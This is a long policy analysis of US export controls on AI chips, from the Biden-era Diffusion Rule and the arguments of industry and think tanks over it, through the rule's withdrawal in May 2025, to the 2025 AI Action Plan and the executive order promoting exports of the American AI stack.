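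American control over supply could weaken, however. Rhodium Group pointed out that Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips on older machines, though with a higher share of defects. The Dutch and Japanese governments had not stopped their companies from servicing equipment already installed in those factories. This risk is partly why Anthropic insisted that the time for export controls was "now—not later".

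### Why a licence for every country

If the United States restricts sales only to China and a list of suspicious neighbours, smuggling can move to countries not on the list, a problem the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares to whack-a-mole. The United States imposed controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because of diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. New controls there might push it to India or Latin America. Carnegie suggested that officials who tired of this might return to something like the three tiers, preferably in a simpler and stronger form.

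A worldwide licence requirement leaves smugglers no uncontrolled country to move to. This argument doesn't depend on AGI, and the evidence for smuggling is fairly good, though Anthropic's submission mixes strong examples with weak ones. Its best example is from Singapore, where prosecutors were investigating a case involving $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic describes as a scheme to send Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. A weaker example is the 53,000 banned chips that reached China through a South Korean company for $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic's own figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s works out to more than $23,000 each, so the Korean shipments can hardly have been AI chips of that class.

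Supporters also saw gaps in the BIS rule. Anthropic wanted BIS to lower the limit on small orders, because 1,700 H100s per buyer was enough to attract smugglers. Sixty shell companies with convincing papers and no visible common owner could have collected more than 100,000 of the chips. Anthropic also proposed requiring any country with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips.

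A worldwide licence requirement also depends on how well BIS can enforce it, and Anthropic asked for more money for the agency. CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's main security aims but urged policymakers not to write controls the government couldn't implement. It also warned that even a short pause could set off stockpiling. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended technology that verifies where a chip is, which would ease enforcement without capping the number of chips.

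### "American rails"

The same officials also wanted other countries to use American AI. In the fact sheet, the White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and it praised the rule's treatment of trusted cloud companies for "keeping frontier training at home". Sullivan told Axios that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist advising Trump's transition team, had argued to him that a national security adviser should care about whose rails AI applications ran on as well as about what could go wrong. Sullivan considered this fair.

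Sullivan had already included the idea in his October speech, under the slogan "protect and promote". China was building its own digital infrastructure abroad, and he wanted to offer countries something more attractive before they committed to a system that would be expensive to leave. This distinguishes the rule from what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a strategy of control, which would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies.

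The caps were supposed to reconcile the two aims. A hospital, a bank or a ministry needs far less computing power than a company training a frontier model, so BIS could set limits high enough for most customers but too low for a leading training cluster. Sullivan had promised broad access to computing power "behind the bleeding-edge" that could still transform health, agriculture and manufacturing.

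A customer who wanted more chips than the cap allowed could become a validated end user, which required it to stop depending on Chinese AI chips. Otherwise it had to rent computing power from a validated cloud company, usually an American one. Either way, the limit on American chips would tie the customer more closely to American technology. Rhodium Group inferred that this was deliberate, and that Washington wanted to lock in foreign dependence before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

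The percentages for trusted cloud companies worked similarly. For every chip an American company placed in the middle tier, it needed at least three in the top tier, two of them in the United States, so beyond a certain point it could expand abroad only if it also expanded at home. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such a condition in the export regulations.

The whole case for the rule depended on foreign customers having nowhere else to buy and not resenting the terms too much. Opponents soon attacked both assumptions.

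### How much of the rule the argument supports

Someone who believes only that Chinese companies buy chips through third countries has good reason to support a narrower rule, with the worldwide licence requirement, the buyers' certificates, the vetting and the twice-yearly reports. A cap on unvetted buyers might also be defensible, because it limits how many chips can go missing in one country. But a limit on companies that have passed the vetting is hard to justify on this basis, because an operator under regular inspection does not become more likely to smuggle chips when it has more than 320,000 of them.

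That limit assumes that a very large cluster in the wrong place is a problem even if every chip stays where it should. Sullivan gave Labenz two reasons. One was that the United States, having relied on the Middle East for oil, should not come to rely on it, or on anywhere else, for computing power. Anthropic made a similar argument by pointing to chipmaking, where the American share of world production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. It warned that without a policy to prevent it, the United States could become a net consumer of foreign computing power within three to five years.

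This is a respectable argument for people who expect no AGI. It supports the requirement that American cloud companies keep half their computing power at home, but it does little to explain why BIS capped a Swiss company building in Switzerland with its own money. Anthropic's answer was that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for the United States and other countries to all build at once. Chips that Switzerland did not get would be available to American developers. Anthropic was one of those developers and said that supply limited their computing power, so it stood to gain from the policy it recommended.

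Sullivan's other reason does involve AGI. Labenz worried that someone might set off a process of AI self-improvement at a huge data centre in Saudi Arabia, beyond American jurisdiction. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that leading training runs should not take place in the Gulf, or in many other countries. If self-improving AI is years away, the location of a training run matters much less.

So the claims about AGI matter most to the case for the caps on vetted foreign companies. Someone who doubts that AGI is near could still support even these caps as insurance. Suppose they would do ten times as much good if AGI came soon and the leader stayed ahead as they would do harm otherwise. They would then be worth having if the chance of that outcome were above one in eleven, or about 9%. But both conditions have to hold. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving soon, and the leader a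 one-in-five chance of staying ahead if it does, gets 10%, barely above the threshold. Sullivan never put numbers on any of this, and small changes to the ones used here would reverse the conclusion.

People who think the harm would be large also judge the trade-off differently. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the competition is a "marathon" to spread AI through the economy, and rejects the view, common in national security circles, that it is a sprint to AGI that will be decided in a few years. If the competition is a marathon, losing a foreign customer to a cap does serious harm.

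### If the lead is only a few months

The caps kept approved foreign operators a year behind, so they are valuable only if a year's lead is valuable. Supporters therefore have to explain what the extra year would be used for.

The most ambitious answer is that AI will speed up AI research. If one country is six months ahead when it builds a system that triples the pace of its research, it will have done 18 months' worth of work at the old pace by the time its rival builds the same system. The gap in ability will have grown a great deal, but the rival will still be only six months behind in time and able to go just as fast. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use its better AI to hold the rival back, or gain some military advantage before the rival catches up. Anthropic's "decisive strategic advantage" depends on something like this happening.

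Another, more modest answer is that even a temporary lead gives time to prepare. Months of exclusive access to a model that finds flaws in software, for example, could be used to repair them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, suggests that the benefit would be temporary. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and enforcement may eventually demand more than a government can sustain. On this account, controls can still be useful, but only if someone uses the time they provide.

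In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to equal American ones within the year. He thought the United States would still keep an important advantage because it owned many more chips, and better ones, which it could use to transform its economy and shape AI abroad. Labenz summed up Heim's position as a hope that America could field ten times as many AI workers.

This version of the argument holds even if rivals copy every new model within weeks. It fits the Diffusion Rule less well, because BIS had concentrated on training and left the H20 and rented inference largely unrestricted. It also makes the policy harder to describe as narrow. Labenz asked whether a Chinese citizen might conclude that the United States was trying to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan said that this was neither the aim nor the likely result, but that China's technology companies were too close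 to its military for anyone to sell them chips for civilian use only. He also said he did not know where the ten-to-one advantage in AI workers fit into the argument.

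## January to May 2025: objections to the rule and its withdrawal

Oracle, an American cloud company, criticized the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, had read a draft and predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that the rule would shrink the global market for American chipmakers by 80% and hand it to China. NVIDIA then accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes".

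Both companies had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule without success. Glueck did not show how he arrived at 80%. The figure is hard to reconcile with the final rule, which let 18 allies buy chips freely and let approved operators elsewhere buy hundreds of thousands.

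### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a February 2025 statement by the company's president, Brad Smith, makes a more careful case. A customer choosing a cloud provider wants to know that it can buy more capacity later. Smith wrote that customers in the middle tier had already begun to worry about this and would look elsewhere, which in practice meant China. He compared the danger to China's rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. If he was right, American companies could lose sales even in countries nowhere near their caps.

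The rule's defenders answered that China had little to sell. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his claim that there was not one noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. Anthropic calculated that the newest of them, the 910C, performed 1.04 trillion operations per second per watt, half the 2.08 trillion of Nvidia's GB200. It also cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's 910B chips were made without defects, a share that had not improved in five years. Glueck had argued that a buyer could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that works only if somebody can manufacture the extra chips.

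Defenders of the rule could also argue that American chips were in short supply, so Nvidia could probably have sold in Texas any chip it could not sell in Warsaw. This answers Nvidia's objection better than Microsoft's or Oracle's, because those two companies had already built data centres in middle-tier countries and could not move them.

These replies were strong in early 2025, but the caps were to run until the end of 2027. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about advanced chips had eased. Ren said he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS thought people should take this seriously, and a customer planning a data centre for 2028 had some reason to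 do so, even if no Chinese supplier could have equipped one in 2025.

### Partners in the middle tier

The European Parliament (2025) listed 17 EU member states outside the rule's top tier, including Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic countries. Its members complained that this split the single market. A German company, for example, would have needed American authorisation to move a large cluster of chips from Frankfurt to its own site in Warsaw, although most goods cross that border with few restrictions.

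The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and said the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, warned that the rule could set back Poland's digitalisation strategy and cause tension within the EU. Smith had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million data centre expansion, for which workers in Indiana were building the generators. He found it odd that Washington was pressing Europe to buy more American goods while leaving Poland unsure how many American chips it could have.

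In a second attack, *America Last*, Glueck (2025) asked what Switzerland and Poland had done to be dropped from the list of allies between the draft and the final rule. He also complained that BIS had put Israel in the same group as Yemen and had left out India, Brazil, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Officials answered that the middle tier was not a blacklist. In its January announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised access to advanced models and large clusters for countries and companies willing to accept its security conditions. A government could double its country's cap by giving assurances, and an operator could apply for validation. Sullivan also argued that leading training runs should not take place in the Gulf states.

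None of this explains why BIS left Portugal out of the top tier. BIS had named its criteria but never said which of them Portugal failed, and Glueck noted that the threat assessments cited in the draft did not mention the country as a concern. Even Anthropic asked BIS to consider letting countries with good security and export controls move up. The list of allies was probably the hardest part of the rule to defend, but BIS could have lengthened it without giving up the rest.

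### Complexity and consultation

Critics agreed that the rule was too complicated, though they gave different figures for its length. Nvidia said it ran to more than 200 pages, Glueck counted 168, and Microsoft counted 41 in the densely printed Federal Register. Some of their examples were poor. Nvidia said the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs, but BIS had left exporters free to send gaming cards to most of the world. Glueck argued that an American cloud company would use up its 25% share for the middle tier after building in three and a half countries, at 7% each, and have nothing left for the other 140 or so. That would happen only if the company reached the 7% limit in every country where it built, and at 1% each it could serve 25 countries.

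Glueck's argument about security standards was stronger. Validated data centres had to meet FedRAMP High. Glueck said that this standard requires a data centre to be on US territory or somewhere under US jurisdiction, and that no data centre abroad therefore met it. If that was right, BIS would have had to waive or reinterpret the requirement before the security deadline in January 2026.

He also objected that the number of chips a cloud company could send abroad depended on how many it ran at home, whatever it used them for. So 50,000 chips in Brazil could be lawful for one company and unlawful for another. The percentages make no sense as a measure of danger, but they do serve BIS's purpose of keeping most computing power at home.

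People who supported export controls worried more about whether BIS could run the system. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and cites Nvidia's H800 as an example of the harm done by delay. The Commerce Department realised within a month of the October 2022 controls that the chip got around them, but did not restrict it until October 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank that favoured controls on China, contrasted the rule's complex scheme for allocating data centre investment with simpler measures aimed at China alone. It also wanted BIS to have new tools, including technology to verify where chips are.

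The rule's defenders responded that BIS should get more money, which Microsoft also wanted. Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said he was "thrilled to empower BIS". But companies were due to start complying in May, before BIS could have hired and trained new staff.

Glueck also objected that BIS had written the rule without a public proposal. He wanted the agency to withdraw the text, publish a proposal and listen to industry, and wrote that there was "no AI crisis that can't wait 90 days". Defenders could reply that the public had 120 days to comment before anyone had to comply, twice the delay in the draft Glueck had first seen.

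Anthropic argued against waiting because a pause in the Diffusion Rule would invite stockpiling. It cited the $16 billion worth of H20s, about 1.3 million chips, that Chinese companies had ordered before the United States restricted that chip in the spring of 2025. Fear of stockpiling is a good reason to limit purchases without warning, but it does not explain why BIS needed to introduce standards for windows, guards and cybersecurity without warning when companies had a year to meet them.

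### DeepSeek's R1 as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek released R1 during the week of Trump's inauguration, and Nvidia's share price soon fell by about 17%. Much of the alarm came from the reported $5.576 million cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek had built R1. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told Congress that this figure came from multiplying the 2,788,000 hours of chip time DeepSeek reported using by $2 an hour. It covered only the final successful training run, not hundreds of earlier experiments.

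Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's AI development, because engineers who could not simply add more chips had to find more efficient methods. Once China made good chips of its own, it would have both the chips and the methods. The paper adds that Chinese companies could already buy smuggled chips or rent legal ones abroad.

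Lin and Heim disagreed, arguing that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result roughly every eight months for 12 years, a trend that began long before anyone restricted chips. If scarcity produced better AI, they wrote, the leaders would be start-ups with few chips, not the companies that had spent more than $500 million on them. Amodei thought V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected after a year of ordinary progress.

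Heim and Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that hardware controls take years to have an effect because companies keep using the chips they already have, such as DeepSeek's H800s. They expected the test of the controls to come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but said it was wrong to conclude that developers did not need large numbers of advanced chips.

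On balance, DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence that the early controls had gaps than that chip scarcity helped China. Brookings shows that DeepSeek became efficient under the controls, but not that it would have done worse with more chips. DeepSeek's founder said the chip embargo was the company's main problem.

Most of this debate was about selling chips to China, which the Diffusion Rule had not changed much, but R1 also had implications for the rule's small-order exception. Heim and Huang put the training cluster for V3 at 2,000 H800s. At that size, the reported chip hours would have taken about 58 days. A middle-tier buyer could have done the same work in about 68 days with the 1,700 H100s available under the exception. BIS had therefore set its most generous exception high enough for a company with DeepSeek's skill to train the kind of model that had just alarmed investors.

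The exception was far too large if BIS wanted to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, but less of a problem if the aim was to keep other countries behind the leaders, because the leaders could use DeepSeek's methods too. Heim and Huang accepted that controls would struggle to prevent individual training runs. They expected a larger effect on how widely a country could use AI, since companies typically used 60–80% of their computing power to serve models to users.

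R1 also gave customers an alternative to American models. It was an open model, and Lawfare pointed out that DeepSeek had published smaller versions that ran on a good laptop. Glueck expected countries short of American chips to adopt Chinese models from Chinese cloud companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in its comment to BIS that American developers needed users worldwide because those users' data would help improve the models. However, at least at first, a company in Riyadh that downloaded the full R1 would still have wanted Nvidia chips to run it for many people.

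Amodei drew the opposite lesson from Glueck's. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but were unlikely to hide $100 billion worth. If controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that they could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Three months later, Anthropic's comment to BIS dropped that qualification without explaining why.

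### The announcement of 13 May

The Trump administration sided with the rule's critics and withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying. AP reported that the withdrawal followed a week of promises to alter the policy. In the same week, Trump visited the Gulf and a large AI campus was announced in the United Arab Emirates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its official reasons for rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries"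 while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said it would issue a replacement in the future, but the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the agency gave no date and did not indicate what the replacement would contain.

That press release is a revised version, which BIS had posted by 16 May, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In the first version, the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission and planned to formalise it with a Federal Register notice. In the second, it "announced" a rescission and planned a regulation. BIS also softened its language on Huawei's Ascend chips, from saying that using them anywhere in the world violated American export controls to warning of the "risks" of using them.

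Neither version repealed the rule, because BIS had created it by publishing amendments to the export regulations in the Federal Register and had to publish another rule to remove them. Until then, the text remained in the regulations, and officials had orders not to act on it. Kessler or a successor could change those orders without anyone else's approval. The press described the rule as rescinded, but some lawyers were more careful. Reed Smith (2025) wrote of an "intent to rescind", and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) used "initiated".

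Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on model weights, so developers could not tell whether it would disappear or come back in another form. It also reports that BIS intended to avoid long comment periods and go straight to interim final or final rules, so companies that had complained about too little consultation could not expect more of it from the new administration.

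### The guidance issued the same day

With the announcement, BIS published three documents explaining how it interprets existing regulations. The documents are not regulations themselves, but ignoring them could increase a company's penalty for a violation.

The most aggressive guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and extends to any Chinese-designed chip above the control threshold. BIS reasoned that the designers of such chips had probably used American software, or the manufacturers had probably used American equipment, which brought the chips under the foreign direct product rule. Sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chips back would then probably both have required American licences. If those licences had not been obtained, a violation had probably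 occurred before the chip reached a customer.

General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service a product if they know that it is connected with such a violation. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. BIS had now said publicly that this probability was high, so a company that installed Ascend chips would have difficulty claiming that it did not know. The company was supposed to ask its supplier for proof of the licences. Possible penalties include prison, fines and the loss of access to American exports. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

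Steptoe, a law firm, stressed that the guidance applies to companies anywhere, even those with no American connection of their own. Crowell & Moring, another firm, wrote in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a prohibition. China's Commerce Ministry objected (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). BIS could hardly punish every company in China that used a Huawei chip, but a bank or cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that also needed American suppliers had more to fear. Critics of the Diffusion Rule had warned that its caps would drive such customers to Huawei. BIS was now lifting the caps and threatening customers who still chose Huawei.

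The second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), deals with Chinese companies' use of American chips. In it, the agency updated its earlier opinions and warned that training AI models can help China and other arms-embargoed countries with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Akin Gump lists three activities that may therefore need a licence. The first is supplying chips to anyone, including a cloud company, who will use them to train a model for a party headquartered in those countries or Macau. The second is transferring chips already abroad for such training. The third is any support for such training from an American person, such as through a contract or a job.

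Each of these needs a licence only if the company also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai company that rents H100s in Malaysia could therefore keep renting them for an ordinary commercial model. Its Chinese headquarters would be a warning sign that the supplier had to look into, as Morrison Foerster explains, but would not by itself mean that a licence was needed. BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers, for training a model for those military-intelligence or weapons uses, even if the company had broken no rule. This document relied on the model's purpose, which a customer can lie about, whereas the Diffusion Rule had limited training by size, which an inspector can check.

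The third document is a guide to spotting smugglers. It lists 11 red flags and seven steps for checking customers, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks. The red flags include a buyer that never ordered advanced chips before October 2022 and one that shares an address with a company on a government blacklist. BIS recommended that exporters find out who ultimately owns the customer and visit its data centre or send an independent auditor.

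An exporter with an order for 60,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned company could now in practice ship without a licence, roughly as it could at the end of 2024, though it had more questions to ask first. BIS would no longer get the certificates and twice-yearly reports that were meant to track such chips under the Diffusion Rule. For people who had supported the rule mainly because of smuggling, losing these records mattered more than losing the caps.

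### What the withdrawal left unsaid about AGI

BIS gave two reasons for withdrawing the rule, both about the rule's drawbacks. It did not argue that AGI was far off, that the first country to build it would gain no lasting advantage, or that the caps would have failed to protect America's lead. The press release ends with a promise to maintain "global AI dominance", which could mean better models, more computing power or more customers.

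This silence is weak evidence of what officials believed about AGI, since the Biden administration's published reasons for the rule had not mentioned it either. An official could also expect AGI within two years and still want the rule gone, perhaps because it was too complicated to work or because the controls on China seemed sufficient. The stated reasons do imply that the Trump administration thought the caps were worth less than the trouble they caused. If it had believed that a year's lead over every foreign operator might decide the contest with China, it would probably have been willing to offend Switzerland.

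Glueck opposed the rule but took AGI seriously. He said the United States had to control two things abroad: the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and frontier models that might lead to AGI. He argued that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses too much electricity to hide, so the government should identify who owned and used the few that existed and regulate those. Such a rule would have exempted banks, hospitals and ordinary cloud services while letting the government monitor the very large clusters, which matter most to concerns about AGI. Microsoft proposed nearly the reverse. Its plan would have removed every cap but kept the security standards and restrictions on use, so a vetted company could have built a cluster of any size in Switzerland.

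BIS adopted neither idea in May 2025. Large sales to the Gulf still required a BIS license under the 2023 controls, but the agency gave up any practical control over how many chips went to Switzerland or Malaysia until it wrote a replacement rule. Steptoe reported speculation that the administration would instead negotiate over chips in trade talks with individual countries.

Glueck and Anthropic came closest to disagreeing about timing. Glueck saw no crisis that could not wait 90 days, while Anthropic told BIS in April that powerful AI might be only 18 to 36 months away (90 days is about a sixth of the shorter estimate).

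## July 2025: the AI Action Plan and the case for worldwide adoption

On 23 July 2025, ten weeks after BIS told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, Trump released an AI Action Plan and signed Executive Order 14320, which directed federal agencies to promote exports of American AI. The two documents explained why the administration wanted foreign countries to have American chips and promised government help to companies selling them. They did not replace the Diffusion Rule, and BIS had not yet issued a replacement.

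### Exports in the Action Plan

The plan covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) names David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, as a co-author. In the diplomacy part, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the administration wrote that the United States must export its whole AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join America's AI alliance. It said that failing to meet this demand would be an "unforced error" because these countries would turn to America's rivals.

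Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the Action Plan has no list of favoured countries and no quantity limits, though it leaves out what a government must do to join the alliance. Janet Egan, a researcher at CNAS, saw the plan as a clear break with a policy focused on restriction. She thought the new approach would need sustained diplomacy to rebuild America's reputation as a reliable partner.

The plan's only concrete recommendation on promoting exports is for the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages covering the full AI stack. The government's diplomats and development lenders would help close deals that meet American security requirements. The executive order turned this recommendation into instructions with deadlines.

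### What Executive Order 14320 ordered

The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up an American AI Exports Program. The Secretary also had to issue a public call for proposals from "industry-led consortia", groups of companies that would bid together. Each consortium had to offer a package with five layers:

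1. Hardware such as chips and servers, along with data storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for moving and labelling data.
3. AI models and systems.
4. Measures to keep those models and systems secure.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or farming.

For a foreign health ministry, this might mean a data centre with American chips, software to prepare hospital records, a language model, protection against hackers, and a program that helps doctors write up their notes. Few companies sell all of this, so the order called for consortia.

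In its proposal, a consortium also had to name its target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wanted. It had to state how much of the hardware came from American factories, but the order set no minimum. A high minimum would have been hard to meet because the programme depended on chips made in Taiwan.

Consortia also had to comply with export controls. The order did not change which exports needed a licence, so a package with thousands of H100s for Saudi Arabia still needed one.

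Companies had to submit proposals within 90 days of the call. The Commerce Secretary would choose among them after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The selected proposals would become "priority AI export packages", with priority access to several kinds of federal support. The government could lend money or guarantee loans, buy a stake in a project, and pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies. It could also sell political risk insurance, which typically pays out if, for example, a foreign government seizes a data centre. A group of agencies chaired by the Secretary of State would coordinate this support.

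These tools already existed, and the order made their use subject to whatever funds Congress provided, so it offered priority more than new money. The Commerce Department began to carry it out that October.

### The market-share argument

Neither document sets out in full why foreign customers matter so much. Four officials did most of the explaining in speeches and interviews: Sacks, Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Their argument has four premises:

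1. The country whose technology other countries build on wins the AI race. On the day of the launch, in All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, Vance said he wanted the world built on an American technology stack, not on China's or anyone else's.
2. People who have built on one stack tend to stay with it. Lutnick wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, as Quartz reported that July.
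3. Buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. Sacks told Bloomberg Television that this was the reaction "every time" Washington refused a country, according to a transcript on Dailymotion.
4. Market share therefore shows who is winning. Krishnan said exactly this in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

If all this is right, Washington should let most foreign customers buy American AI, and refuse a sale only when the security risk is worse than losing the customer. Trump made the same point at the launch. According to San José Spotlight, he saw giving up the race and forcing America's partners to use rival technology as the greatest threat of all.

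Sacks gave the most specific measure of success, an 80% share in five years, but what he was measuring changed. In June 2025, according to MeriTalk, he wanted American technology to make up 80% of the world's computing power. In Pittsburgh that summer, he spoke of American companies' share of the AI market and described an 80% share for Huawei as failure, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. By October he meant the whole stack, and he described the Chinese alternative as Huawei's chips combined with DeepSeek's models.

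The choice matters because a customer can mix the two countries' products. A Brazilian company that runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips adds to America's share of computing power and to China's share of models. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens that people generate with each country's technology. Axios called this aspirational, because hardly anyone outside China can measure how much Chinese models are used there.

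None of these measures considers where the chips are. If the world had 100 units of computing power and American companies had designed the chips for 80 of them, the United States would have won by Sacks's June measure, whether 60 of those units were in American data centres or only 10. The Diffusion Rule had tried to control the location of chips through its percentages for cloud companies.

### How strongly customers are tied to a stack

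Sacks supported the second premise with examples from Silicon Valley. An app store with more apps attracts more users, who attract more developers, so an early lead can grow. He thought AI worked similarly, and that everyone in the technology industry found this obvious.

This argument has some merit for chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the biggest gains in AI come from designing models, software and chips to fit each other. DeepSeek shaped parts of its model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, and Google's own AI chips run it poorly. A developer who has done this work loses some of the benefit by switching suppliers. But the example also shows that reliance on American chips does little to secure the rest of the stack, since DeepSeek used those chips to build a Chinese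 model.

Customers can change models much more easily. Many companies use a model over the internet and can replace it by sending the same requests to another model and checking the answers. Another SemiAnalysis analyst, in theCUBE's *Max Kan, SemiAnalysis*, thinks switching is so easy that developers compete mainly on the quality of their models. If so, a large market share this year does little to guarantee one next year, and the app store is the wrong comparison for models.

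The third premise was partly a prediction. In June 2025 Sacks himself put Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). Few Chinese chips were available for export, so a company that Washington turned away in 2025 might have waited or rented computing power from an American cloud provider. BIS's May guidance on Ascend chips had given it another reason to avoid Huawei.

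Sacks also overstated his predecessors' restrictions. He told Bloomberg they had thought the United States shouldn't sell chips to many countries, including the Gulf states. But the Diffusion Rule would have allowed tens of thousands of H100s into Saudi Arabia, and far more through approved operators. Microsoft gave a better reason than Sacks did to worry about caps, arguing that customers look elsewhere before they reach one.

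Lutnick's remark about addiction went further by applying the argument to China itself. Amodei objected that American chips would help China improve its own models, which compete for customers worldwide. Chinese leaders called Lutnick's remark insulting, Tom's Hardware reported, and the government stepped up its efforts to move companies off Nvidia's chips.

### The comparison with Huawei's telecoms networks

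Sacks told Bloomberg that the United States had already lost one such contest, over 5G mobile networks, and did not want to repeat that loss. Huawei had become the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment. The US government then spent years persuading allies to remove Huawei equipment their operators had already bought.

The comparison best fits China's way of selling. Vance recalled a remark by former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers that in Africa the Americans turn up with a moral lecture and the Chinese with a bag of money. Vance thought many governments had since learned that the money came with debts and a loss of control, and would rather work with the United States if it made an effort. He said the leader of a small allied country had recently suggested to him a kind of NATO outside Europe, whose members would share American technology. The loans and guarantees in the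 executive order gave American companies financial backing as well.

CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares AI with an older contest over satellites, in which countries competed through ground stations, service prices, technical standards and help for developing countries as well as the satellites themselves. The infrastructure became a way of organising dependence. This supports the case for selling AI as a package, because a government that has trained its staff, moved its data and built its services around one supplier will find it harder to leave than one that has only bought servers.

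Mobile operators, however, keep much of their network equipment for many years, and new parts have to work with the old ones across a whole country. AI chips wear out sooner and become outdated even before that. Under Biden, BIS treated a generation of chips as about 12 months. A data centre owner who wants to keep up must buy again within a few years and can then reconsider the supplier, although existing software may still favour the old one. The first sale is therefore worth less than it was in 5G, but the customer has to keep buying, and the seller's government can refuse the next order.

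Open AI models also differ from Huawei's mobile networks in that a company can download one for free and run it on another supplier's equipment. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) compared prices for a million tokens of output: $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that good open models were welcome wherever they came from, because more use of AI meant more sales of Nvidia computers. That is true for Nvidia, so the company supplying the most important American layer of the stack has no particular reason to care whether the models running on it are American.

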